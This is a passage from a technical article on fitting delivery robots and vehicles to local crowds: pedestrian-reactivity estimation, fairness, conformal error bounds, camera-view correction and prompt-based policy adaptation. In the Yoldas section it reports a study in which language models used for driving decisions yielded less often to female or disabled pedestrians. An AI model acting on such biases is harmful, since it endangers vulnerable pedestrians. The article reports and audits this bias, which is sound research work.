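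If real people adapt in the same way, pedestrians in a town with considerate drivers will be used to walking straight into the road. A robot that counts on them to jump back could therefore be more dangerous there than in a town with aggressive traffic.

The simulated pedestrian's collision rate is far higher than a real pedestrian's would be, though CARLA's standard walker did much worse, at 23.3%. Part of the reason may be the scoring. A safe crossing is worth 160 points more than a collision, while waiting ten seconds loses 2 points, so the pedestrian gains by accepting a collision risk of up to 1 in 80 to save ten seconds. Hardly anyone would knowingly make that trade. The training also discounts later rewards, which makes the pedestrian even more impatient. Wang, Ebel and colleagues chose the rewards themselves, and mostly checked only that the model's behaviour changed in the same direction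 as people's. The further training also fitted the pedestrian to the local vehicles without any recordings of local people. Engineers would need such recordings before using it to represent the old town's residents.

### Estimating who will make way

A robot can also adjust to people as it meets them. Santjoko and colleagues' method for this, RCRA, distinguishes two kinds of pedestrian. Reactive pedestrians take the robot into account when they choose their path, while non-reactive ones avoid only each other.

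RCRA trains a cautious policy in simulated crowds where nobody reacts to the robot, then freezes it and trains a LoRA adjustment in crowds where everybody does. The adjustment has about 3,500 weights, compared with 2.5 million in the policy, and changes only the layers that relate people to the robot and choose its actions.

The researchers also trained a separate network, the estimator, to use about two seconds of movement to estimate the probability b that each pedestrian is reactive. The simulator provided the correct answers for training. Because the robot's own behaviour affects the estimator's input, the researchers let the robot navigate using the estimator, added the resulting situations to the training data and retrained the estimator. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 84.8%.

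In use, the robot combines the probabilities into a single scale κ between 0 and 1, and runs with the weights

θ = θ_cautious + κ · Δθ

where Δθ is the learned adjustment, so a κ of 0 gives the cautious policy. κ is a weighted average of the values of b, with each pedestrian's weight given by

w = (1 − d/5) · cos(ψ/2)

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres and ψ is the angle between the robot's heading and the pedestrian's direction. Anyone more than five metres away has a weight of zero.

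Suppose a pedestrian one metre straight ahead has a b of 0.1, and another, four metres away and directly to the side, has a b of 0.9. Their weights are 0.80 and 0.14, so κ is (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.9) / 0.94, or about 0.22. A plain average would give 0.5, and the robot would rely much more on the person in front to step aside. Engineers can also shift the scale with a setting η:

adjusted κ = ηκ / [ηκ + (1 − η)(1 − κ)]

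Setting η to 0.5 leaves κ at 0.22, while setting it to 0.3 would lower κ to 0.11. The robot needs no further training at the new site.

Santjoko and colleagues tested RCRA with 20 simulated pedestrians in a square 12 metres across, using five types of crowd. In one crowd nobody reacted to the robot, and in another everybody did. A mixed crowd had equal numbers of pedestrians who reacted and who didn't, in random positions, and a clustered crowd kept these two groups in separate areas. In a changing crowd, each pedestrian switched between reacting and not reacting about every five seconds on average. The table gives the estimator's accuracy, followed by each policy's success rate and its average path length in successful runs.

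| Crowd | Estimator accuracy | Cautious policy | Policy trained on reactive crowds | Policy trained on all five crowds | RCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reactive | 87.4% | 97.2%, 16.5 m | 59.5%, 11.6 m | 91.9%, 15.1 m | 95.5%, 15.8 m |
| Reactive | 90.4% | 100%, 16.2 m | 99.2%, 10.7 m | 99.5%, 13.9 m | 99.3%, 11.0 m |
| Mixed | 84.6% | 98.6%, 16.6 m | 82.4%, 11.3 m | 96.7%, 14.6 m | 96.1%, 13.6 m |
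| Clustered | 84.4% | 97.1%, 15.4 m | 82.9%, 10.8 m | 97.6%, 14.7 m | 94.9%, 13.0 m |
| Changing | 77.1% | 98.9%, 16.4 m | 81.8%, 11.6 m | 97.0%, 14.7 m | 94.5%, 14.1 m |

Among people who never made way, the policy trained on reactive crowds collided in about 40% of runs. RCRA avoided most of those collisions and still took nearly the shortest path when everyone made way. Its estimator was also clearly more accurate than BDDS, an older statistical method that averaged 72.2% even though it was given each pedestrian's destination.

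RCRA's average path was 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's, but in the three crowds that contained both kinds of pedestrian, RCRA collided in 4.9% of runs and the cautious policy in 1.8%. For a delivery robot, a path two or three metres shorter is not worth more than twice as many collisions. The policy trained on all five crowds, which has no estimator, collided in 2.8% of runs. Better estimates would solve only part of the problem, because RCRA still collided in 3.6% of runs when the researchers gave it the correct labels.

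Real people are also harder to read than simulated ones. Santjoko and colleagues trained a version of the estimator on recordings of pedestrians near a moving robot and tested it on other recordings from the same dataset. It averaged 73.0% accuracy across the two kinds of pedestrian, compared with 68.8% for BDDS.

Santjoko and colleagues told the real robot which pedestrians were reactive, so its trials did not test the estimator. They leave that test to future work. The scored trials also used virtual pedestrians. RCRA succeeded in all 30 runs and the policy trained on reactive crowds in 23, and RCRA's path was 26.3% shorter than the cautious policy's. This is evidence that the mixing works on real hardware when the labels are right.

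### Whether local adjustment is fair

Fitting a robot's behaviour to a neighbourhood can increase the risk to people who differ from their neighbours. If nine out of ten people in a district step aside, a robot that sets κ to 0.9 for everyone there will be quick and usually safe, but the tenth person may be blind or unable to move quickly enough. Residents could also fairly object if a robot drove more aggressively in their district than in the next one because of assumptions about who lives there.

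Local driving data can also contain prejudice. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to yield. A policy that imitated those drivers accurately would make Black pedestrians wait longer too, and a realism score like NOMAD's could rate it higher for doing so.

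Yoldas and colleagues tested whether language models, which some researchers use to guide driving decisions, have similar biases. They took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added a characteristic such as gender or disability, and changed nothing else. Qwen-3, a model with eight billion parameters, stopped in 92% of the scenes when the description gave no gender, but in 61% when the pedestrian was female. When the pedestrian was "paralysed", it stopped in 10%. Most of the differences for GPT-4o, a much larger model, were not statistically significant.

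Their tests with images are weaker evidence, because the scenes differed in other ways and the models guessed each pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classed as having fair white skin and for none of those it classed as having dark skin. All these models answered questions about a single moment rather than driving, so the results are little evidence of how cars now on the road behave. They are still a good reason not to give a model descriptions of a pedestrian's personal characteristics. On average, the models chose to stop more often without that information. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering it out but haven't tested how well that works.

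A robot can adjust to what people do without knowing which group they belong to, and this is the best reply to the fairness objection. RCRA's estimator, for example, receives positions and movements but no images and no labels for age, disability or ethnicity.

Group labels can also be poor predictors of individual judgments. Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Passable for Whom?*, used a survey in which 135 people with canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters looked at 50 photographs of pavements and judged whether they could get past. For surface problems, narrow pavements and objects in the way, 30% to 60% of people had a tendency opposite to their group's. Maia and colleagues predicted each person's answers and measured the error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Predictions based only on which aid a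 person used scored 0.550. Adding eight of the person's own answers about other photographs lowered the score to 0.479, which was better than the 0.514 from knowing how other users of the same aid had judged the same photograph.

A little evidence about an individual was therefore more useful than very good evidence about the group. Passers-by won't fill in a questionnaire for a delivery robot, so it has to rely on a few seconds of their movement. Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support for relying on behaviour. Across both countries, a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without predefined groups, improved their predictions of the gaps people chose and the paths they took.

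Still, age and disability affect how people move, so an estimator can make more mistakes about some groups even if it never receives a group label. It might mistake a wheelchair user swerving around a broken slab for someone making way, and the robot would then move less cautiously at the wrong moment. RCRA's simulated pedestrians all had the same top speed and used the same collision-avoidance method, so the 84.8% accuracy doesn't measure performance in such cases.

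To find these mistakes, engineers have to compare error rates between groups, which requires group labels for the people in the test data. The labels can still be kept out of the robot's own inputs. But the comparison can be difficult in practice. GPT-4o refused to answer questions about the characteristics of people in images, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of that part of their audit.

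Engineers can also limit the harm from mistakes by making the robot cautious with everyone at first and bolder with a person only after that person has visibly made way. RCRA doesn't quite do this, because it still treats a pedestrian with a b of 0.5 as half reactive. Lowering η helps. In the mixed crowd with correct labels, reducing η from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the success rate from 96.7% to 97.4% and lengthened the average path only slightly, from 13.8 to 14.2 metres.

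A robot that waits for evidence from movement may react too late to children, since a child standing on the kerb may give no sign of being about to run. Knowledge of the local population is useful here, and it is much harder to object to if it is only used to add caution. Engineers who know when a school day ends can make the robot slow down for everyone on the school's street at that time, without depending on a detector to pick out the children.

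## Recalibrating the robot's confidence at a new site

Slowing down outside a school at closing time makes sense because nobody can forecast very well where children will run. A robot's confidence in its forecasts should fall there too, but it may not, because its network learns how confident to be from the same data it uses to learn forecasting. Suppose that on the campus, 90% of the delivery robot's forecasts of where someone would be a second later were right to within 40 centimetres. In the old town, where people dart between market stalls, perhaps only 65% are. The network's weights haven't changed, so the robot still allows 40 centimetres for error. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, add that the problem compounds because both the forecasts and the policy that acts on them can fit the training crowd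 too closely.

Engineers can correct the margin without retraining anything. They measure the forecasts' errors in the old town and calculate an error bound, which is a distance the errors should stay within, for example, 90% of the time. This confidence calibration for one place doesn't improve the forecasts, but it makes the robot leave a more suitable amount of room for their errors.

### What a robot does with an error bound

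The simplest way to use the bound is to add it to the distance the robot keeps from people. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives its robot a radius of 0.35 metres and each pedestrian a radius of 0.25 metres. With a bound of 0.40 metres, the robot has to plan for at least a metre between its centre and the person's forecast position, plus any extra clearance the engineers want.

CoCoNav's planner proposes a path that makes progress towards the goal, with a penalty for passing close to people. A separate check then compares every step of the path with the forecasts and their bounds. If the path fails, the robot checks a set of prepared alternatives, which include slowing down and braking either straight ahead or in a turn, and picks from those that pass. If none passes, it brakes anyway and logs that it could not certify any action. It would be sensible for a delivery robot with a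 remote operator to ask for help at that point, but it would have to stop first because a person needs several seconds to understand the scene.

### Turning 50 local errors into a bound

The standard way to calculate the bound is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain in detail. For forecasts of pedestrians, it has three steps:

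1. Run the forecaster on n local encounters and record each error, the distance between where the person was forecast to be and where they went.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 errors and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the bound is the 46th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in a ranking with the old ones, the chance that it is no larger than the bound is 46/51, or 90.2%. Using the 45th smallest error would lower that chance to 88.2%, below the target.

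A 99% target can't be met with 50 errors, because 51 × 0.99 rounds up to 51 and there is no 51st error. The target requires at least 99 errors. With exactly 99, the bound is the largest error, so a single unusual encounter can determine it.

The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how good the forecaster is. If the forecaster is bad, the bound is just too wide to be useful. But the errors must come from recordings that the forecaster didn't train on, so engineers who fine-tune it on recordings from the old town have to hold some of those recordings back.

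The 90% is an average over all the sets of 50 errors that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, warn that when the set is small, a bound's coverage (the share of new errors within it) is often below the target. For 50 independent errors, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 46 and 5, so there is a 43% chance that it is below 90% and an 11% chance that it is below 85%. With 1,000 errors, it would usually be within two percentage points of the target.

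The bound also applies to one person at a time. If the robot is among ten people whose forecast errors are independent, all ten stay within their 90% bounds only 35% of the time. Guo and colleagues instead bound the square root of the sum of everyone's squared errors. This covers the whole crowd at once, but it requires a larger margin around each person. If ten people are each 0.3 metres from their forecast positions, the combined error is 0.95 metres, and the robot has to allow that much for each of them.

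### When the crowd changes

The claim that the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the errors were just as likely to arrive in any other order. Independent encounters with an unchanging crowd satisfy this assumption. Fifty consecutive errors from one person's walk generally don't when the next error comes from someone else, because the fifty are too similar to one another. The engineers should therefore collect errors from many people on several days.

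Even if they do, the assumption fails when school ends. Suppose that 10% of the people who supplied the errors were children, and that the resulting bound covers 95% of errors for adults but only 45% for children. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as intended. When school ends and 60% of the people on the street are children, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%. This drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of people, as did the change in the conflict rate in the earlier example.

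Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured a loss of this kind in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using data on the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was 90.2% without resampling and 82.2% with it.

### Reweighting the errors

One repair is to give more weight to errors from situations that are more common at the new time or place. This brought average coverage in Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment back up to 90.8%. When the change is in the mix of a few groups, the weights are easy to calculate. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give each error the weight

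(group's share of the new crowd) / (number of errors from that group)

and then add up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 0.9. The error at that point is the new bound.

In the school example, suppose the 50 errors came from 45 adults and five children. At closing time, each adult's error has a weight of 0.4/45, or about 0.009, and each child's has a weight of 0.6/5 = 0.12. Leaving out even one child's error would reduce the total weight to at most 0.88, so the bound has to be at least as large as the largest of the children's five errors.

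Coverage can fall below 90% by as much as the largest single weight. That weight is 0.12 here, so only 78% coverage is guaranteed. With errors from 60 children and at least 40 adults, the loss would be at most one percentage point. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that the full loss can occur in the worst case, though they expect a smaller loss in typical cases. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 50 errors have an effective sample size of about 13.

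This method is useful for a street robot because the robot doesn't need to recognise children. The engineers need only a rough estimate of the share of children in the crowd, which they can get by counting people at the school gate. The method assumes that people within each group behave as they did when the engineers collected the errors. If children walk calmly with their parents in the morning and race each other home in the afternoon, no reweighting of the morning's errors will give the right bound for the afternoon. For the same reason, the method can't correct an interaction shift, so errors from the campus are a poor substitute for local ones.

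The guarantee is also still an average over the crowd. A new bound that covers 98% of errors for adults and 85% for children meets the 90% target at closing time, but errors for children are still more likely to exceed it. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for children if they have recorded at least nine errors for them, the minimum for a 90% target. The robot would then have to either recognise children or, more safely, use the largest of the groups' bounds for everybody.

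### Updating the bound as the robot moves

The other repair needs no knowledge of who is on the street. The robot finds out a moment after each forecast whether the person stayed within the bound, and it can use that to adjust the next one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with the rule

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − miss(t))

where α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the value that the system currently uses to choose the bound, miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the bound. Each forecast within the bound raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

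Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. After T forecasts, the gap between the two is at most

(the larger of α(1) and 1 − α(1), plus γ) / (γT)

With α(1) = 0.1 and the same γ, this is 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, and it takes 18,100 forecasts to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts that to 1,900. But then three misses in a row push α(t) from 0.1 to below zero, which makes the bound infinite. The proof relies partly on the fact that an infinite bound can't miss, but a robot that obeyed such a bound could never move near anyone.

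*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over a stream of data. A system that missed every forecast during the busiest tenth of the day and none at other times would meet a 10% target exactly. The update would react long before the system missed that many in a row, but it reacts only after misses, so it gives no protection to the first child who runs out. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each group separately. If most passers-by are adults, the average can stay on target while the bound regularly fails for children.

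Guo and colleagues use a related update and extend the guarantee from forecasts to the robot's actual clearance. The long-run share of moments when the robot is too close to someone is at most the sum of the target miss rate, the share of moments when its tracker has lost a pedestrian, the share when it has no certified action, and a term that shrinks over time. On a crowded street, the terms added to the target could easily exceed it. A person the detector misses entirely has no forecast and no recorded error, so the bound would not reflect a high rate of missed detections for children, like the one in the early detector audits.

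### A policy trained with error bounds

Yao and colleagues' system, GenSafeNav, makes the bounds part of the policy's training. It forecasts each pedestrian's next five positions and adjusts a separate bound for each forecast directly in metres. At the middle of its three adjustment speeds, a miss widens the bound by nine centimetres and a success narrows it by one. The system runs all three speeds at once and favours whichever has worked best recently.

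The policy receives the forecasts and the bounds as inputs. Training rewards it for reaching its goal and penalizes it when the robot enters the area that a bound marks around either of a person's first two forecast positions, or comes too close to where someone is now. The training method raises the weight on this penalty when the average penalty is above a set limit and lowers it when the average is below. The policy therefore learns to avoid places where someone might soon be, and the penalties give it feedback much more often than collisions alone would.

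The researchers trained it in the simulator later used to test RCRA, among pedestrians who ignored the robot. Under the same conditions, it reached its goal in 96.93% of runs. They then changed the crowd in three ways. In the first test, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to two metres per second. In the second, all the pedestrians followed a different model of how people avoid each other. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives success rates as percentages. SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier learned policies, and the next two columns are versions of GenSafeNav's own network without the cost.

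| Crowd | SafeCrowdNav | CrowdNav++ | No bounds | Bounds as inputs only | GenSafeNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89.1 | 86.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Some people faster | 69.7 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| Different avoidance model | 91.3 | 92.5 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| Tight groups | 75.7 | 81.8 | 71.1 | 83.1 | 94.1 |

GenSafeNav did best in every crowd, and its lead was larger with faster people and with groups. (The abstract's "over 8.80% higher" success rate in familiar conditions is a relative figure; the difference is 7.8 percentage points.) The different avoidance model was a weak test of robustness, because every learned policy did better with it than in the familiar crowd. With faster people, GenSafeNav still collided in about one run in eight, more than four times as often as in familiar conditions.

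Giving the policy the bounds as inputs helped a little with faster people, and adding the cost helped much more. No version combined the same kind of cost with fixed margins, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjusting the bounds and how much from teaching the robot to keep away from where people are heading. The quality of the forecasts seems to have mattered surprisingly little, since a version that assumed everyone would keep walking at their current speed and direction did about as well in all four crowds.

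The bounds also failed to protect a policy that had learned to rely on people making way, a weakness RCRA showed in its tests too. When Yao and colleagues moved such a version of GenSafeNav to a crowd that ignored it, it collided in 49.5% of runs. If a robot moves to a town where people are less likely to make way, the crowd it trained with may therefore matter more than its error bounds.

### Harder changes in the crowd

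*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, October 2026) reports a tougher test of GenSafeNav. GenSafeNav succeeded in 97.3% of runs in a familiar crowd, but only 70.6% when 11 or 12 fast walkers crossed its route from both sides and 77.4% when streams of people merged in front of it. When three quarters of the pedestrians sped up partway through a run, it succeeded in 69.8% of runs and collided in 30.1%.

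The bounds were often wrong in these crowds. Yao and colleagues had measured coverage of 90% to 92% against a target of 90%, but in the crossing crowd, Li and colleagues found that coverage for forecasts one step ahead was 88% early in the runs, 52% at ten seconds and 91% at twenty. The mathematical guarantee doesn't hold here because the system caps each bound at one metre so that the robot can still move. The updates also take time to adjust the bounds. Yao and colleagues observed that the initial bounds for a newly tracked person could be too small for several steps, and on a busy pavement many people are in view for only a few seconds.

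Li and colleagues' own system replaces the circles with ellipses. If the forecaster mostly misjudges how fast people walk, the errors lie along the direction of travel, and a circle wide enough to contain them wastes space on both sides. The ellipses took up 60% less area on average and covered 81% of errors in the crossing crowd, up from 77% with circles but still nine points short of the target. The robot collided with someone in 21.4% of runs, down from 26.8% with GenSafeNav, though part of that drop came from a change in training that puts more emphasis on the worst runs.

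### When caution blocks the pavement

Wider margins take up space that other people need. With a bound of 0.5 metres, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a pedestrian who takes up 0.5 metres need 1.6 metres to pass each other, which fits on a two-metre pavement. If the engineers raise the target from 90% to 99% and the bound grows to 1.2 metres, passing takes 2.3 metres and the robot has to wait. On a busy afternoon it could wait for a long time, and someone in a wheelchair might have to go into the road to get round it, even though the wider margin would look like a success in the collision statistics.

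Guo and colleagues saw planners freeze in this way when they compared CoCoNav with ACP-MPC, a planner that treats adaptive bounds as strict limits on where the robot may go. With eight simulated pedestrians walking towards it, ACP-MPC took an average of 102 seconds and never reached its goal within the time limit, while CoCoNav took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In a separate test, ACP-MPC's bounds repeatedly jumped to infinity when the crowd changed. Ten runs per setting are too few for precise rates, but the gap is very large. CoCoNav avoids most of the freezing by using the bounds to check a finished plan. If a bound is large, the robot looks for another action instead of the planner being left with no solution.

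GenSafeNav is also slower. In familiar conditions, it took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 12.9 for the version without bounds. Engineers can make it faster but less cautious by training with a higher cost limit. In one series of tests, tripling the limit cut the average time from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but raised the collision rate from 2.8% to 6.2%.

Santjoko and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who steps aside also departs from the forecast, so a robot that widens its margins after every error can end up giving more room to someone who has just made room for it. Conformal prediction works with any measure of error, so engineers might avoid this by recording how much closer a person came to the robot's path than forecast. Someone who stepped aside would then get a negative score and wouldn't widen the bound.

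This would make the errors depend even more on how the robot drives. People may keep their distance from a robot that hesitates and cut in front of one that doesn't, so errors collected during a cautious first week may no longer be exchangeable with those that follow once the robot drives less cautiously. The engineers would need to collect a new set after any change that affects how the robot moves, including a change to the bound.

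## Changing the inputs, the rules or the permitted area instead of the policy

Engineers can fit a robot to a place without changing its policy's weights. They can widen an error bound so that the robot leaves more room, change the policy's inputs, correct the actions it proposes, or keep the robot away from situations it handles badly. A policy with extra inputs is written π(a | o, c), where a is the action, o is the observation and c is context such as a map or a written instruction. Changing o or c changes the robot's behavior without changing π. Inputs constrain the robot least because the policy may use them poorly, whereas a ban on entering a street applies whatever the policy proposes.

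### Local maps

A detailed map includes things that a robot's sensors can't detect yet. In August 2025, Reuters gave the example of San Francisco's steep streets, where a car climbing a hill can't detect what is over the top. Waymo's cars combine high-definition maps with sensor data to recognise objects and plan a path. A stored map also means that a car doesn't have to work out the lanes as it drives. The best camera-based method did badly at that task in unfamiliar neighbourhoods.

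Maps go out of date, however. A survey of the old town would show a delivery robot the steps behind a parked van but not scaffolding that went up this morning. The robot still needs sensors good enough to detect when the map is wrong, and a policy that acts on their readings.

### Correcting the view from a moved camera

The most detailed tests of changed inputs use robot arms. Many arm policies rely on a fixed camera that watches the table, and they can fail if someone bumps the camera. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 94.8% of trials with the camera in its usual place, but in only 62.5% across 1,599 variants with the camera moved. In the variants the researchers examined closely, the arm set off in roughly the right direction, but the size of its movements was off by 17% to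 28%.

Their remedy is to redraw each image as the original camera would have seen it, then give that image to the unchanged policy. It needs one reference image from the original camera, that camera's position relative to the robot, and a 3D model of the arm. It then works in three steps:

1. A ready-made network, VGGT, estimates how the camera has moved and how far away each point in the image is.
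2. The system places those points in three dimensions, projects them into the original view, and fills any gaps from the reference image.
3. It draws the arm's moving parts from the measured joint angles and lays them over the scene.

Each pixel of the result comes from the drawn arm where the arm covers the scene, and from the redrawn scene everywhere else.

The method has to draw the arm separately because VGGT reconstructs thin, moving metal badly. On one group of 408 variants, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.7% of trials without correction. Redrawing everything from VGGT's estimates lowered that to 72.8%, because the arm came out torn and scattered. With the full method, the success rate was 91.4%.

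*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also recreates the original view, but with a network that synthesises the whole image. Heo, Woo and colleagues tested it on real robots, even with a handheld camera. Lyu and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, giving AnyCamVLA the moved camera's true position. The table shows success rates over all 1,599 variants.

| Policy | No correction | HOMEWARD | AnyCamVLA |
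|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 62.5% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| π0.5 | 76.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| π0 | 68.0% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenVLA | 3.6% | 26.4% | 26.0% |

AnyCamVLA prepares the policy's images with a network fine-tuned on images from the benchmark. Without that fine-tuning, the network lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on a set of long tasks from 33.7% to 20.5%. Leaving the policy unchanged may therefore just move the local training into the network that prepares its images.

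HOMEWARD needs no such training, but it can reduce performance when there is little to correct. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 6.1 percentage points under the smallest camera shifts, and that of a version already fine-tuned on moved cameras from 95.7% to 91.1%. It also did much worse than AnyCamVLA when the camera moved a long way round the table. HOMEWARD was tested only in simulation, and it corrects only the camera that watches the scene. In the Tartu experiments with π0.5, moving the wrist camera reduced performance more than moving the scene camera.

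Switching to a new model of delivery robot with lower-mounted cameras would create this problem, but moving the same robot to a new town wouldn't, because its cameras move with it.

### Learning from a few trial movements

Another option is to give the policy data from which it can infer what has changed. *In-Context World Modeling for Robotic Control* (2026) describes a robot that first makes some movements unrelated to its task. A short record of these movements and what the cameras saw then stays among the policy's inputs during the task. If the gripper moved ten centimetres forward and appeared to move diagonally across the image, the record contains evidence about where the camera is.

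This has the same purpose as system identification, but the policy infers what it needs without a separate search for physical values or any change to its weights. It presumably has to learn to use such a record during its original training.

In simulation and on real robots, the method clearly outperformed standard policies when the camera was in a new position. The researchers write that standard policies also struggle with different robot bodies, but the improvement reported in their abstract is for cameras. A delivery robot might use the same idea by braking a few times in an empty square to learn how slippery the cobbles are, though this wouldn't teach it whether shoppers step aside.

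### Steering a policy with prompts

Written instructions can also adapt a policy if it was trained to follow them. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 accepts a prompt that can name both the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the current step, such as picking up the peeler. Other parts of the prompt give the desired speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot is making a mistake, and how to control the joints. The prompt can also include pictures, generated by a separate image model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

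During training, Ai and colleagues left out parts of the prompt at random, so the policy learned to work with incomplete prompts. When they run the policy, they always prompt it for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace, set at the 15th percentile of the task's completion times in the training data.

The company tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed them much more reliably than the company's earlier policies did. It could also follow some instructions that contradicted its training. In the training recordings, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse. π0.7 could do the reverse when asked, but only with the help of the generated pictures. This is encouraging for local calibration, since a robot in a new place may have to do the opposite of what its data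 taught it. But reverting to trained behavior, which is harmless when an arm puts food back in the microwave, could cause a crash if a car drove on the right in Singapore.

π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, although nobody had recorded those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as experienced human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time (80.6%). The training data did include UR5e arms doing other jobs, so this was a new combination of robot and task, not a wholly unfamiliar robot.

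Long, unfamiliar tasks were harder. π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked it to, but it could load the fryer when a person gave it instructions one step at a time. Ai and colleagues then used such coaching sessions to train a second policy to give the instructions, and it did about as well as the human coaches. This approach requires further training, but nobody has to record new arm movements.

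Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. They admit that with such a large dataset, it is hard to be sure a task is new. An 80% success rate would be far too low for a delivery robot crossing a road, but it might be enough for finding the right doorbell if the robot can ask for help.

### Searching for prompts that work

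A less obvious prompt sometimes works best. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to move a hammer to a plate and then grasp a mushroom. The arm instead put the mushroom on the plate and picked up a spoon. Naming the hammer seemed to make the policy fail, while "move down and grasp" worked.

Their method, SARL, finds such prompts by trial and reward. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, looks at the scene and suggests prompts. SARL keeps the first 32, 64 or 100 suggestions and learns a value Q(s, ℓ) for each prompt ℓ in each situation s, which estimates how much reward will follow. It then picks prompts with the probability

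P(ℓ | s) = exp Q(s, ℓ) / Σ exp Q(s, ℓ′)

where the sum runs over the available prompts. If three prompts have values of 2, 1 and 0, SARL picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so it mostly uses the best one but keeps trying the others. The unchanged policy carries out the prompt for a moment, and SARL moves the prompt's value towards the reward received plus the average value of the prompts it might pick next. In this way, a prompt that only sets up a later success still gets credit for it.

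Under the original prompts, the policies succeeded close to 0% of the time on most tasks. SARL raised this to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 attempts. On several tasks, methods that adjusted the robot's movements while keeping one prompt didn't improve at all, because the movements they started from were too far from the right ones. Letting the vision-language model choose the prompts without this learning helped less. For example, the model prompted the arm to "drop" a piece of sushi in a bowl, and the arm let go too early.

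SARL made significant progress on all four real-world tasks and on five of ten simulated ones. It matched the other methods on a sixth that was already nearly solved, and no method solved the remaining four. Each real-world score comes from ten trials, so eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 45% and 97%. Bhatia and colleagues also gave SARL three demonstrations of each real task. They started from versions of π0.5 already fine-tuned on data from the type of robot or simulator they used, so the prompts brought out skills the model had learned in earlier training.

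SARL is slow because it consults a large model as it goes, and it can't help if the policy reacts to every prompt in the same way. It also learns by failing. Dropping a hammer forty times does little harm, but a delivery robot could safely learn to cross a tram line this way only in simulation.

### Giving the robot the local traffic code

Prompts tell a policy what to do, while traffic law says what it may not do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, tried to apply local law without retraining the car. Their system, LLaDA, takes a plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected, and the text of the local driver's handbook. Suppose a car that follows Californian rules plans to turn right at a red light in New York, and someone honks. LLaDA then does the following:

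1. It asks GPT-4 for one or two keywords based on the plan and the unexpected event.
2. It searches the handbook for paragraphs containing those keywords.
3. It gives GPT-4 the paragraphs and the plan, and asks for a corrected plan.

The corrected plan is to wait, because New York City generally bans turning right on red. Supplying only the relevant paragraphs matters because the rest of the handbook can distract the model.

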